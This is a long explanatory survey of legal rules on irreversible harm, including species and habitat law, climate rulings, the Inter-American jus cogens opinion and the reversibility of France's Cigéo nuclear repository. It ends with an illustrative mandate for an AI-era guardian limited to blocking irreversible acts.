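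Worries about the courts had some basis. In 2024 a judge in Maryland threw out the biological opinion that Gulf drilling depended on, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could stop or seriously slow all its work there. But the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a replacement in May 2025, without a gap. *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, by Earthjustice, a law group that opposes the exemption, adds that the Act wasn't constraining Gulf production and that officials had denied no permits under it.

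The replacement opinion found that without precautions, drilling could jeopardize the Rice's whale, of which the service estimated in 2022 that 51 remained. It set out precautions, including measures to stop ships from hitting the whales, and the companies were following them. An exemption looks close to impossible under the ordinary test because a reasonable alternative was already in use, but the security route avoided that question.

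A defender could reply that Congress wrote section 7(j) for emergencies, when a government can't wait for hearings, and that an interruption to about 15 percent of US oil output during a war would be serious. That argument supports a short exemption better than this one, which applies to existing leases and to new ones issued through 2029. The biological opinions behind the exemption assume a lease may last 40 years, so some drilling could remain exempt until the late 2060s. A critic quoted in The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) also doubted that avoiding environmental laws would speed up production at all.

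The whales keep some protection under the Marine Mammal Protection Act and under measures that the offshore agencies had imposed before the wildlife review. Several groups had sued by early May. If they win, the companies will have to resume the precautions, but a ruling can't bring back any whales that ships have killed in the meantime. With about 51 whales left, each death removes about 2% of the species.

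### Limestone pavement near Galway

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992, the law at issue in the Białowieża logging case, allows national authorities to approve a project only after making sure that it won't harm the "integrity" of a protected site (Article 6(3)). The directive doesn't define integrity, so the EU's Court of Justice had to define it in *Sweetman* (2013).

Ireland's planning board had approved a bypass around the city of Galway. The road would permanently destroy about 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement, which is bare, fissured rock that glaciers exposed. The protected site around Lough Corrib held 270 hectares of it, so the road would destroy about 0.5% of the total. The board accepted that the local effect would be severe but concluded that it wouldn't harm the integrity of the site as a whole. Peter Sweetman, an environmental campaigner, challenged the approval.

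The Court ruled that a project harms a site's integrity if it is liable to prevent the lasting preservation of the features for which the government protected the site. One of those features was limestone pavement, a "priority" habitat, meaning a type in danger of disappearing. Permanently losing any part of it, however small, was enough to harm the site's integrity. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court, had contrasted such a loss with a trench for a buried pipe, which workers could fill in. She warned that a weaker rule would expose protected sites to "death by a thousand cuts".

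At least for priority habitats, the European test is therefore whether the harm is irreversible, regardless of its size, whereas Preston's method in Australia weighs both. The European approach is easier to apply and harder to weaken, but the permanent loss of half a percent of a site can now block a road that might take thousands of cars out of a city.

Article 6(4) allows a government to approve a harmful project if there is no alternative and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. The government must then compensate for the harm so that the European network of protected sites stays coherent. If the project would harm a priority habitat, the only permitted reasons are human health, public safety and major environmental benefits, unless the government first obtains an opinion from the European Commission. Nobody can make new glacial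 pavement, so compensation for the Galway road would have meant protecting or improving existing pavement elsewhere, which would have helped the network without restoring what the road destroyed.

Ireland didn't get that far with the Galway approval. The planning board had relied on its finding of no harm, and Ireland's Supreme Court quashed the approval after the ruling. The local authorities went back to planning a road on a different route.

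In other cases governments have used the exception for ordinary economic reasons. In 2000 the Commission accepted Hamburg's plan to fill in part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal bay on the Elbe, so that Airbus could enlarge its factory. In December 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU changed the test. An emergency regulation required authorities to presume that renewable energy projects serve an overriding public interest and public health and safety. Health and safety are among the few reasons that justify harming a priority habitat without asking the Commission. A 2023 directive turned the presumption into lasting law.

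The legislature has decided in advance that wind farms are needed badly enough to justify an exception, so developers no longer have to prove this to officials case by case. They must still show that there is no alternative and compensate for the harm. The change is easier to defend for wind farms than it would be for factories, because the emissions that wind farms avoid would also cause permanent damage.

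### The German carbon budget

In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to the country's 2019 climate law by a group of mostly young people, including the activist Luisa Neubauer. The law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, but it didn't adequately specify how the cuts would continue after 2030.

The court used a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that Germany could still emit while doing its share to limit warming. The government's environmental advisers had put it at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The law's schedule would leave less than one billion tonnes after 2030, about two years' worth at the rate allowed for 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes some emissions, a country that had used up its budget might have to restrict travel, building and work abruptly.

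The judges held that the law irreversibly shifted that burden onto the years after 2030. The plaintiffs could complain at once because lawmakers were already making the later restrictions unavoidable. This resembles the reasoning about the point of commitment in the American leasing cases, although those concerned forests rather than people's future freedom.

The ruling doesn't forbid emissions, and the court rejected the claim that the 2030 target was itself too weak. It said climate protection doesn't automatically outrank other interests, but carries more weight as warming gets worse. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. It acted within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and moving climate neutrality forward to 2045. In 2024 it kept those targets but dropped the binding yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport, which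 had become politically awkward. One weakness is that the budget rests on uncertain estimates and on a disputed view of Germany's fair share. The judges acknowledged the uncertainty but thought it didn't entitle lawmakers to ignore the estimate.

### A ban that no treaty can override

In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) answered in Advisory Opinion 32/25, dated 29 May 2025 and released on 3 July. By four votes to three, it declared that a prohibition on human conduct that may irreversibly affect the "vital equilibrium" of the common ecosystem is a norm of jus cogens, a rule from which no state may depart, even by treaty. Accepted examples of such norms include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture.

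In paragraph 288 the Court lists conduct that can directly cause irreversible effects of this kind:

- large-scale, irreversible clearing of primary forests that are crucial to wildlife, climate and water cycles
- destruction of biodiversity, or extensive and lasting damage to it, with a mass and irreversible loss of species
- persistent, large-scale pollution of fresh water, the oceans or the atmosphere, with lasting and irreversible effects on species and ecosystems
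- irreversible changes to the natural cycles of carbon, nitrogen or phosphorus, for example through extreme climate change

The list also includes large-scale radioactive pollution and severe ocean acidification. The Spanish text presents them as examples of pollution, but the punctuation in the English text groups them with the altered cycles.

The examples set a high threshold. The Galway road would fall far short of it, and the loss of the Rice's whale alone probably wouldn't meet it either. But the Court doesn't say how long recovery must take for harm to count as irreversible, and it uses "irreversible" to describe the conduct the examples are supposed to illustrate. It also states the rule in two ways. The formal conclusion covers conduct that *may* have an irreversible effect, while paragraph 294 refers to causing "massive and irreversible damage". A forest company could break the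 first version by taking a risk that never materializes. Attribution is also difficult in the climate example, because no single power station alters the carbon cycle irreversibly, though thousands together may.

The majority based the ban's rank on the rights to life and health, which international law already protects, partly through peremptory rules that no state may set aside. People can't enjoy those rights on a planet that can no longer support them. Under the "principle of effectiveness", judges should interpret legal duties so that they achieve their purpose, and if a state can't fulfil one duty without first fulfilling another, judges should recognize that other duty too. The majority concluded that a duty to preserve the ecosystem's balance must therefore exist and be peremptory. It added that the rights couldn't be secured in any other way, that the duty had a basis in general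 principles and growing international agreement, and that it didn't contradict existing law.

The argument supports the existence of the duty better than it supports the duty's rank as jus cogens. Governments can't protect life without a food supply either, yet nobody thinks every duty concerning farms has that rank. The majority might answer that people can replace a failed harvest but can't reverse damage to the climate. That is a good reason to want a stronger rule, but it isn't evidence that states have accepted one.

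Under the established method, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is jus cogens if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes it as one that allows no departure. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on clarifying international law, takes "as a whole" to mean a very large and representative majority of states.

The Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, dissented on this point. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López* (2025), she wrote that no such consensus exists. Even the Paris Agreement leaves states wide discretion, and environmental law generally works through reasonable care and proportionality. A government may permit some damage after an impact study, which would make no sense for torture. She also thought the majority had confused *jus cogens* with obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all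 other states. She was willing to put irreversible environmental damage in the second class. Any state could then object to it, but a conflicting treaty would remain valid.

Judges Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto dissented. Pérez Goldberg objected that the majority had turned effectiveness from a tool for interpreting rules into a source of higher-ranking rules. In a 2023 case about pollution in La Oroya, Peru, the same court had only called for the "progressive recognition" of such a ban. Cerqueira reports in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* that Pérez Goldberg found it hard to understand how the consensus missing in 2023 could have appeared in little more than a year.

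Markus Gehring defends the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025). He concedes that the Court didn't follow the Commission's method and that several states had disputed the idea before the International Court of Justice. But he argues that the requirement of acceptance should be more flexible when human survival is at stake. He adds that almost every state has joined the climate treaties, so it is hard to tell whether states act out of a general legal conviction or because they signed. He also cites support from states in several regions, including Vanuatu, Panama, Ghana and Burkina Faso.

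This support falls well short of a very large majority. The point about treaties explains why the evidence is hard to interpret, but it is not itself evidence of support. Another sympathetic article, published by Verfassungsblog in June 2026, still calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" one in terms of the sources of law.

If other courts accepted the finding, treaties that conflicted with the ban would be void, and a state couldn't escape the ban by having objected from the start. So far, other courts have not taken it up. The International Court of Justice, in its climate opinion a few weeks later, called the relevant duties *erga omnes* and didn't mention jus cogens. *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026), a list that the climate policy institute IGSD updated in September, describes nine decisions that engage with the recent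 climate opinions, and none of its descriptions mentions the jus cogens finding.

Judges have used other parts of the opinion. A Colombian tribunal relied on it to recognize the rights of a high-altitude wetland and prohibit new mining licenses there. A Brazilian court drew on it when suspending the licenses of a coal mine and power plant. Costa Rica's constitutional judges cited it when they gave the government 18 months to include climate change in impact assessments. In each case, the judges had a specific duty to enforce and didn't need an absolute ban.

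Cerqueira expects that later judges may avoid invoking the ban on irreversible harm, and there is a precedent. In 2006 the Inter-American Court declared that the duty to investigate crimes against humanity was jus cogens, but its recent judgments have avoided repeating this.

### The bans side by side

| Ban | What it covers | Who decides | Override | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
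| World Charter for Nature | Any activity likely to cause irreversible damage to nature | Each state for itself | None | No body can enforce it |
| US Endangered Species Act | Federal actions likely to jeopardize a listed species or damage its critical habitat | The agency and the wildlife services, with review by courts | Committee vote, or a security finding by the Secretary of Defense | Congress exempted Tellico in 1979; the committee exempted Gulf drilling in 2026 |
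| EU Habitats Directive | Projects that would harm the integrity of a protected site | National authorities, with review by courts | Overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and the state compensates | The Galway approval fell; the EU later presumed an overriding interest in renewable energy |
| *Neubauer* | Climate laws that leave too much of the burden to later years | Parliament, with review by the constitutional court | No fixed exception, but judges weigh other interests | Parliament raised its targets in 2021 and loosened the limits on sectors in 2024 |
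| Advisory Opinion 32/25 | Conduct that may irreversibly upset the balance of the planet's ecosystem | States, and any court that accepts the finding | None, even by treaty | Courts have cited the opinion for other points |

The two bans with no override don't appear to have stopped any project on their own, possibly because their legal status is weak, so their record doesn't prove that an absolute ban can't work. *TVA v. Hill* is better evidence that it can't, because the ban in that case was binding and had no exception, and Congress added one five months after the decision.

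The committee's members held much the same offices when it refused to exempt Tellico as when it exempted Gulf drilling. The different results therefore probably owe a good deal to what the law required the members to find, though different presidents had also chosen the members.

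## Keeping a project reversible by legal requirement

Most of the bans that bind in practice require someone to approve or refuse a project before the harm happens. French law on nuclear waste postpones part of that decision. It allows a repository that is meant to be permanent but requires the operator to keep it reversible for at least a century, and it defines "reversible".

The project, Cigéo, would put about 83,000 cubic meters of France's most dangerous radioactive waste into a layer of clay 500 meters below the village of Bure, in the northeast. The waste will stay hazardous for several hundred thousand years. Andra, the state agency for radioactive waste, applied for permission to create the repository in January 2023. *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026), a report for the French parliament's science office, gives 2050 as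 the approximate date for the first radioactive packages to go underground and 2080 for the first high-level waste. Operations would continue until about 2150.

### What French law means by reversible

Article L. 542-10-1 of the Environment Code, which Parliament rewrote in 2016, defines reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) quotes the definition in full.

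A draft in the French Sénat had used a blunter phrase, the capacity to go back on decisions already made, which was also the older meaning. Laponche (2024), in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ*, a critical study of the project, traces the condition to the early 1980s, when it meant that later generations could reverse the choice of deep disposal. The final text does include retrieving waste packages, but only in ways and for a period "consistent with" the strategy for operating and closing the site, so the closure plan limits the right to retrieve waste.

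The operator has to achieve reversibility by building gradually, keeping the design adaptable and running the site flexibly. Students at the École des Mines de Paris (2026) concluded that some of the project's features serve its ability to evolve more than its reversibility. Room for an extra gallery, for example, would help France store waste from new reactors without making the old waste easier to retrieve.

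The article also sets out who decides what, and when:

1. The government authorizes the repository by decree and sets the minimum period of reversibility, which can't be shorter than 100 years.
2. Andra starts with a pilot phase, during which every package must remain easy to retrieve. It has to carry out retrieval tests.
3. Andra reports the results. A national scientific commission, the nuclear safety authority and local governments comment, and the parliamentary science office evaluates the report.
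4. The government presents a bill that adapts the conditions for reversibility. The safety authority can then authorize full operation, but only if the site guarantees reversibility as the law requires.
5. Only Parliament, by passing a law, can authorize final closure.

Until 2016, the government needed a law from Parliament before it could authorize the repository. That vote now comes at the end of the pilot phase, so members will have test results to consider. But by then Andra will have spent roughly €9.7 billion on initial construction, and radioactive waste will already be underground. Both will make it harder for Parliament to refuse, as in the gas-field example. The article doesn't specify what would happen to the waste if Parliament rejected the bill.

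### What the Constitutional Council accepted

Environmental groups argued that a century was too short because, after that, people could not undo the choice even if the repository had irremediably damaged their water. The Constitutional Council ruled on the challenge on 27 October 2023.

France's Constitutional Council based its ruling on the right to a healthy environment in the Charter for the Environment, read with the Charter's preamble. When legislators adopt measures that could cause serious and lasting environmental harm, they must ensure that choices made to meet present needs don't compromise future generations' ability to meet their own, and they must preserve those generations' freedom of choice. The Council didn't rely on the Charter's precaution article, so the harm had to be serious and lasting but not necessarily irreversible.

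The Council agreed that burying this waste could cause such harm, but it upheld the law because it found the combined guarantees sufficient. These include the possibility of retrieval, the hundred-year minimum, research in an underground laboratory, a public debate, the pilot phase and the rule that only Parliament can authorize closure. The Council also gave weight to Parliament's aim of not leaving the whole burden of the waste to later generations. It would not consider whether another method might be better, as long as the chosen one wasn't "manifestly inappropriate" given current scientific knowledge.

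Legislators must therefore protect later generations' freedom of choice, but they may allow that freedom to end. A hundred years of reversibility covers about four generations, and the waste will outlast thousands of generations. The Council could hardly have required permanent reversibility, because then nobody could ever close the repository. But most of the guarantees it listed are procedures that end when the site closes, so they would do little to protect someone living above it in the year 2500.

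The Conseil d'État, which had referred the question to the Constitutional Council, then found that the project met the statutory requirement of reversibility. Its English summary of the ruling, *Storage of radioactive waste*, nevertheless calls deep disposal a "permanent solution".

### Licensing in 2026

Cigéo does not yet have its authorization. In *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the nuclear safety authority (ASNR) found the safety case mature enough for this stage. It asked for more evidence later on several points, including fire, explosions and the seals that will close the galleries, but didn't consider these gaps a reason to refuse authorization.

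A public inquiry into Cigéo ran from May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions. The inquiry commission gave a favorable opinion in August with two reservations, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). It wanted stronger parliamentary oversight of the pilot phase, particularly of its limits in time and space, and follow-up reviews devoted to reversibility. The limits matter because a pilot phase that kept growing would put more waste underground before Parliament voted.

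Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported on 14 September that the inquiry was an essential step towards a possible authorization. The government would then decide, and Amblard and Salmon thought the decision could come in 2027.

### Fifty years in the United States

The American requirement is narrower and easier to check. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a repository's design must allow the operator to retrieve spent fuel for reasons of health, safety or the environment, or to recover its valuable contents. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general rule, 10 CFR 60.111, the operator must be able to start retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after emplacement begins, unless the Commission sets a different period. The rule for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, 10 CFR 63.111, uses the same figure.

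Waste is "retrievable" if it can be removed on a "reasonable schedule", which the rule defines as about the time it took to build the repository and put the waste in. If construction took ten years and emplacement thirty, retrieval could take forty. In practice, the tunnels have to stay stable and the containers strong enough to move. A license applicant must also describe how it would retrieve the waste and where it would store it afterwards.

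These rules require a design and a plan for retrieval, but they don't require the operator to practice retrieving real waste. The Commission can also allow backfilling or permanent closure before the 50 years are over. The rules were never tested at Yucca Mountain. The Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008, but the government abandoned the project two years later without placing any waste there.

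The American period starts on an identifiable date, but the French article doesn't specify when its century begins, which leaves the start date to the decree. That date matters because the high-activity waste arrives late. The table applies both rules to Cigéo's planned dates, assuming the government signs the decree in 2027.

| Rule | Period ends | Years left for waste that arrives in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
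| French minimum, counted from the decree | 2127 | 47 |
| French minimum, counted from the first radioactive package in 2050 | 2150 | 70 |
| US rule, counted from the first radioactive package in 2050 | 2100 | 20 |

France's former nuclear safety institute wrote in 2017 that waste packages should stay retrievable throughout Cigéo's operation. If Andra follows that advice, the starting date may not matter much, but it would if a later government wanted to close the site early.

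### Power, equipment and money

A project is legally reversible if somebody still has the authority to change course. It is technically reversible if workers and machines can carry out the change, and financially reversible if there is money to pay for it. A project can remain reversible in one of these ways but not in another.

Parliament's control over final closure protects legal reversibility, much as a no-surface-occupancy lease reserves the government's power to refuse drilling. Technical reversibility depends on the state of the tunnels. The clay at Bure slowly squeezes any opening, which helps seal in the waste but means the storage cells have to withstand that pressure for more than 100 years. Robots need enough space to grip each package and working rails to carry it away. The packages will also rust, although Andra has shown members of the parliamentary science office how robots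 might clean them before removing them.

Andra plans to close the site in stages, and each stage makes retrieval harder. Technical reversibility could therefore disappear gallery by gallery before Parliament considers the bill on final closure. Parliament would still have the legal power to reject the bill, but most of the waste might already be behind seals by then.

Reversibility can also end in law before it ends in practice. If Parliament authorized closure in 2100 and Andra hadn't yet filled the tunnels, engineers could still reach the packages, but Andra would no longer have a duty to keep them within reach. Losing the duty is less serious than losing physical access, since a later Parliament could pass another law.

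Financial reversibility looks like the weakest of the three. The companies and agencies that produce the waste must pay for Cigéo, and in 2026 the government put its total cost at €37 billion. Amblard and Salmon describe two funds, one for studies and preparatory work and another for construction, operation, closure, maintenance and monitoring. Neither list includes retrieval, though some retrieval equipment might count as part of operation. Laponche told them he doubted that EDF, the state electricity company, could still afford to set money aside, while an EDF manager said the company had already provided for its costs.

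Even a dedicated fund could fall short. Suppose retrieving a faulty batch of packages in 2110 would cost €10 billion, and the producers start a fund in 2030. If the fund earns 2 percent a year above inflation, they need to put in about €2.1 billion. If it earns only 1 percent, that sum grows to about €4.5 billion, less than half the cost. Some of the producers may no longer exist by then, and people would still have the legal option to retrieve the packages but not enough money to do it.

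Retrieved waste also needs somewhere to go. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), a position paper from the association of French local nuclear information committees, recommends planning for retrieved packages that the Cigéo repository can no longer take back. It also calls for a study of how the cost of retrieval would vary with a package's location in the repository.

### The case for closing sooner

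Keeping a repository open creates risks of its own, because it needs ventilation, maintenance and guards until it is closed and can rely on the rock. Amblard and Salmon report that the people they heard generally considered the operating phase, rather than the distant future, the critical period for Cigéo.

One reason is fire, since about 18 percent of the packages contain waste set in bitumen, which burns. Andra argues that a fire couldn't spread after closure because there would be no oxygen, but there will be oxygen during operation. Some packages also give off hydrogen, which can explode. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned the site while it was still open, as they might in a war or an economic collapse.

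Retrieving waste can itself do harm, because workers could drop or damage a package and handling exposes people to radiation. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national scientific commission, told the science office that any decision to retrieve waste therefore needs a justification. Andra likewise considers retrieval worthwhile only if it brings some advantage over leaving the waste where it is. Amblard and Salmon note that some people will find this position contrary to the spirit of the law.

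A fairness argument supports the same conclusion. The people who used the electricity would leave their great-grandchildren a site to guard and a decision to make. The Constitutional Council accepted a version of this argument when it gave weight to Parliament's wish to limit the burden on later generations.

These objections are strong against keeping the site open indefinitely, but weaker against keeping it open for a limited time. Suppose each year of openness carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident, or about 1 percent over a century. Staying open is worth that risk if the chance that people will discover an equally serious flaw and fix it by retrieving waste is higher than 1 percent. They will probably learn most in the early decades, when the tests are new. The danger of an accident may rise later as equipment ages, so closing eventually becomes the safer choice. A fixed minimum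 period followed by a decision on whether to close therefore works fairly well, although nobody can say that 100 years is the right length.

### Promises that somebody can check

An opponent quoted in a student paper from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) said that reversibility was just a way to get decisions through. That criticism is fair unless an outsider could catch the operator breaking its promise to keep the project reversible.

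A stated period helps only if it has a starting date. The American rule provides one, but the French article doesn't. French law requires retrieval tests during the pilot phase, which is an advantage over a rule that covers only design. But the tests need a standard for failure, and Andra carries out the five-yearly reviews of its own project. Anccli wants Andra to define the criteria and scenarios before the tests begin, so that people can compare results across reviews. It also wants outside experts to check whether the tests were representative.

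The terms of a reserved fund should list retrieval as a purpose and specify how much of it the fund could pay for. The terms of Cigéo's funds don't appear to do so. Amblard and Salmon recommend adding a safety margin to the official cost, but their recommendation covers construction, operation, monitoring and closure, not retrieval.

Cigéo's best feature is its clearly defined decision point, because the law requires Parliament to approve final closure. This safeguard would be stronger if Parliament also had to approve the sealing of any large group of galleries. The science office could help by carrying out the extra evaluation that its report proposes for around 2040, before the first radioactive package is placed underground.

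Anccli also wants the reviews to state plainly what has become irreversible, whether for physical reasons or because of a decision. It expects the first review around 2028, when that list should still be short.

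## Writing the mandate of an AI-era guardian limited to irreversible acts

French law keeps a waste repository open for at least a century so that later generations can reconsider the decision to bury the waste. Several philosophers want to do roughly the same for a much larger set of decisions, by delaying humanity's permanent choices until people have thought much harder about what they want.

### The case for a long reflection

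The best-known version of the proposal is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In his plan, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and comparable disasters to a low level and keeps it there, a condition he calls existential security. People then take time to compare the futures open to them, a period he calls the Long Reflection. He guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this before making "major irreversible changes to our future".

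Settling other star systems is the usual example of an irreversible change. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog essay, points out that if people had done this a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people today might take factory farming. Earlier societies also thought they had avoided major moral errors, so our confidence today is weak evidence that we have avoided them.

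The essay adds that moral theories can differ completely on which future is best. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theories count only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose one future has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each. Under totalism, the larger population is better, by 1 trillion to 500 billion. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, the larger population scores minus 4 trillion and the smaller one plus 450 billion. People who created the larger population on totalist grounds could hardly undo that choice if they later changed their minds.

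William MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) about "lock-in", when one set of values gains permanent control. This could happen if the world's cultures converge too early, or if somebody builds an AI that can impose its makers' values. If lock-in is coming anyway, he would rather lock in values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes that passage and argues that MacAskill pays too little attention to individual conscience, which makes him obtuse about politics. This criticism matters for any guardian, because people who reject the official moral exploration on grounds of conscience might find it as oppressive as any other creed.

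Estimates of how long the reflection should last vary widely. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in these ideas publish, collects figures from centuries to millions of years. Some recent estimates are far shorter because AI could do much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000.

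Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some people in the field now take seriously the idea that the long reflection could last weeks or months. He thinks they are confusing learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, with becoming, which means changing one's values. He argues that AI can greatly speed up learning but can do much less for becoming. If an AI tells a woman that after enough reflection she would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, the forecast doesn't make her want that now. An earlier post from Forethought, the research organization that published his essay, described the reflection as taking thousands of years if people insist on doing it themselves and perhaps months if they defer to AI. Torges replies that deferring would hand the whole future to later versions of ourselves whose values we might find alien.

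### Why a guardian might have only one power

Much of the newer work is about keeping choices open, however long the pause lasts. MacAskill calls this goal viatopia. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his description of it as a society in which existential risk is very low and "many possible futures are still open to us". In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against locking in today's best guesses because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

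He and others have also suggested ways to get there. An outdated version of the essay on viatopia describes a global constitutional convention that people keep extending as they find more questions to consider. *How to make the future better*, from a series MacAskill published in 2025, suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting "offworld resource grabs", through treaties or through decisions by leading countries, especially the United States.

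The case for a guardian whose only power is to block irreversible acts is an inference from these conventions, treaties and national policies. People can reflect while they trade, build and argue, as long as nobody destroys the options they are considering, so the guardian has no reason to control anything else. A narrow power also gives it fewer chances to impose its own idea of a good future. And it can usually lift a mistaken refusal later, but it can't undo an irreversible act it mistakenly allowed. Arrow and Fisher's redwood example uses the same reasoning, and both assume that waiting doesn't itself destroy anything.

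Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, questions whether people can eliminate existential risks without first making irreversible decisions, such as colonizing space. If they can't, the guardian would block the steps needed to make a long reflection safe.

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* made a related objection, that everyone might die while waiting. The commenter also argued that long chains of reasoning, including moral ones, go wrong unless people test them against the world, so people should reflect while they expand into space. This seems right for experiments that people can end. A few towns on the Moon could teach their founders a lot about living there, but dividing up the galaxy would be a poor experiment because nobody could apply what they learned.

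Others want permanent arrangements soon. Rainer Zitelmann argues in Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon* (2026) that settlement needs real property rights, and that the Outer Space Treaty and other legal obstacles could prevent it. A lasting claim to land on Mars is close to what MacAskill wants to delay.

### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

AI law already uses the word "irreversible", but for a much narrower purpose. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. They also include "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same phrase in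 its definition of a serious AI incident.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists what to consider when deciding whether a disruption is irreversible:

- whether someone must rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialized equipment that isn't readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore
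- the permanent loss of a critical node, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
- the loss of a satellite that vacates its orbital slot or frequency and typically takes years to replace

Apart from the lost records, most of these can be repaired, but repair is slow or expensive. The approach resembles the US Senate committee's use of "reasonable economics" in 1969. The contamination entry has no minimum duration, so read literally, it covers a spill that a crew cleans up in a week.

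The examples of a *serious* disruption include "disruption in social and economic activities", which describes almost any power cut, so whether a disruption qualifies depends mostly on whether it is "irreversible". Suppose an AI system shuts down a national grid for two days, but nobody dies and no equipment breaks. The company probably has nothing to report under this heading. If the system instead destroys a substation that takes three years to replace, the disruption could qualify even if engineers reroute the power within hours.

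A company has two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, compared with fifteen for most other serious incidents. If it doesn't yet know whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission tells it to send an initial report anyway. This is sensible when a mistake only leads to an unnecessary report, but a guardian that blocked actions before checking whether they were irreversible would do much more harm when it was wrong.

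The final guidance had not appeared by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A July 2026 law also postponed the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 presumably has little to apply to before then.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, sets out the deadlines in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way to comply. The code gives providers two days to report irreversible disruption of infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers can eventually rebuild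 a substation, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of stolen weights. The shorter deadline therefore applies to the loss that is easier to repair. That order makes sense for a fast emergency response, but a guardian limited to irreversible acts should put the theft of weights first.

### A sample mandate

The mandate below and the three tests and discussion of limits that follow are original to this reference, except for points credited to a named writer. The mandate is an illustration. Nobody has proposed this text, and its figures are only examples. Each clause comes with the legal lesson behind it in parentheses.

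1. Kind of loss: The guardian may block an act only if the act would take away choices about humanity's long-term future, and it must name those choices. (Sunstein's highway shows that every act is irreversible under some description, so a test has to specify what people must be able to recover.)
2. Recovery time: A loss is irreversible if people are unlikely to regain those choices within fifty years. (FAO's range of 5–20 years for the deep sea is easier to check than "a reasonable timeframe".)
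3. Seriousness: The loss must also bind most people alive or most of a later generation. (Rio's "or" literally covers a blasted boulder, while the "and" in France's Charter excludes it.)
4. Evidence: The guardian must publish evidence of a plausible threat and an estimate of what a refusal would permanently cost. The proposer must then show that the threat is negligible. (*Telstra*'s conditions prevent fear alone from stopping a project.)
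5. Point of commitment: The guardian must decide before the first step after which nobody could refuse the act, or realistically would. (An agency that can only attach conditions has already given up its authority to preclude the activity.)
6. Standstill: During a review, which may last one year at most, the guardian may stop only those steps that would close off alternatives. (The standstill duty in the US Endangered Species Act lets other work continue, but its end date is unclear.)
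7. Override: An elected assembly may permit a blocked act by a two-thirds vote, after public hearings and a finding that no reasonable alternative exists. An emergency permit lapses after ninety days. (The security route for Gulf drilling let one official's finding exempt leases for decades.)

Whether fifty years is the right number for the recovery clause depends on how long the reflection lasts. A loss that people can recover from in fifty years hardly matters to a reflection of 10,000 years, because they regain the choice long before they need to make it. If the reflection lasts six months, even a loss that takes two years to reverse would leave people without the choice when the time came to make it. Whoever writes the mandate therefore has to decide roughly how long the reflection will last before choosing the number, and Torges considers that length a choice rather than a fact to discover.

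### The mandate applied to three acts

| Act | Choice at stake | Will people regain it within fifty years? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes to other stars | Whether and how to settle the galaxy | Almost certainly not | Block |
| Signing a permanent division of resources in space | Who uses those resources, and for what | Only if the winners would give them up | Depends on a political forecast |
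| Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model | Who can use the model, and for what | Copies remain, but the model may become obsolete | Depends on what the model can do |

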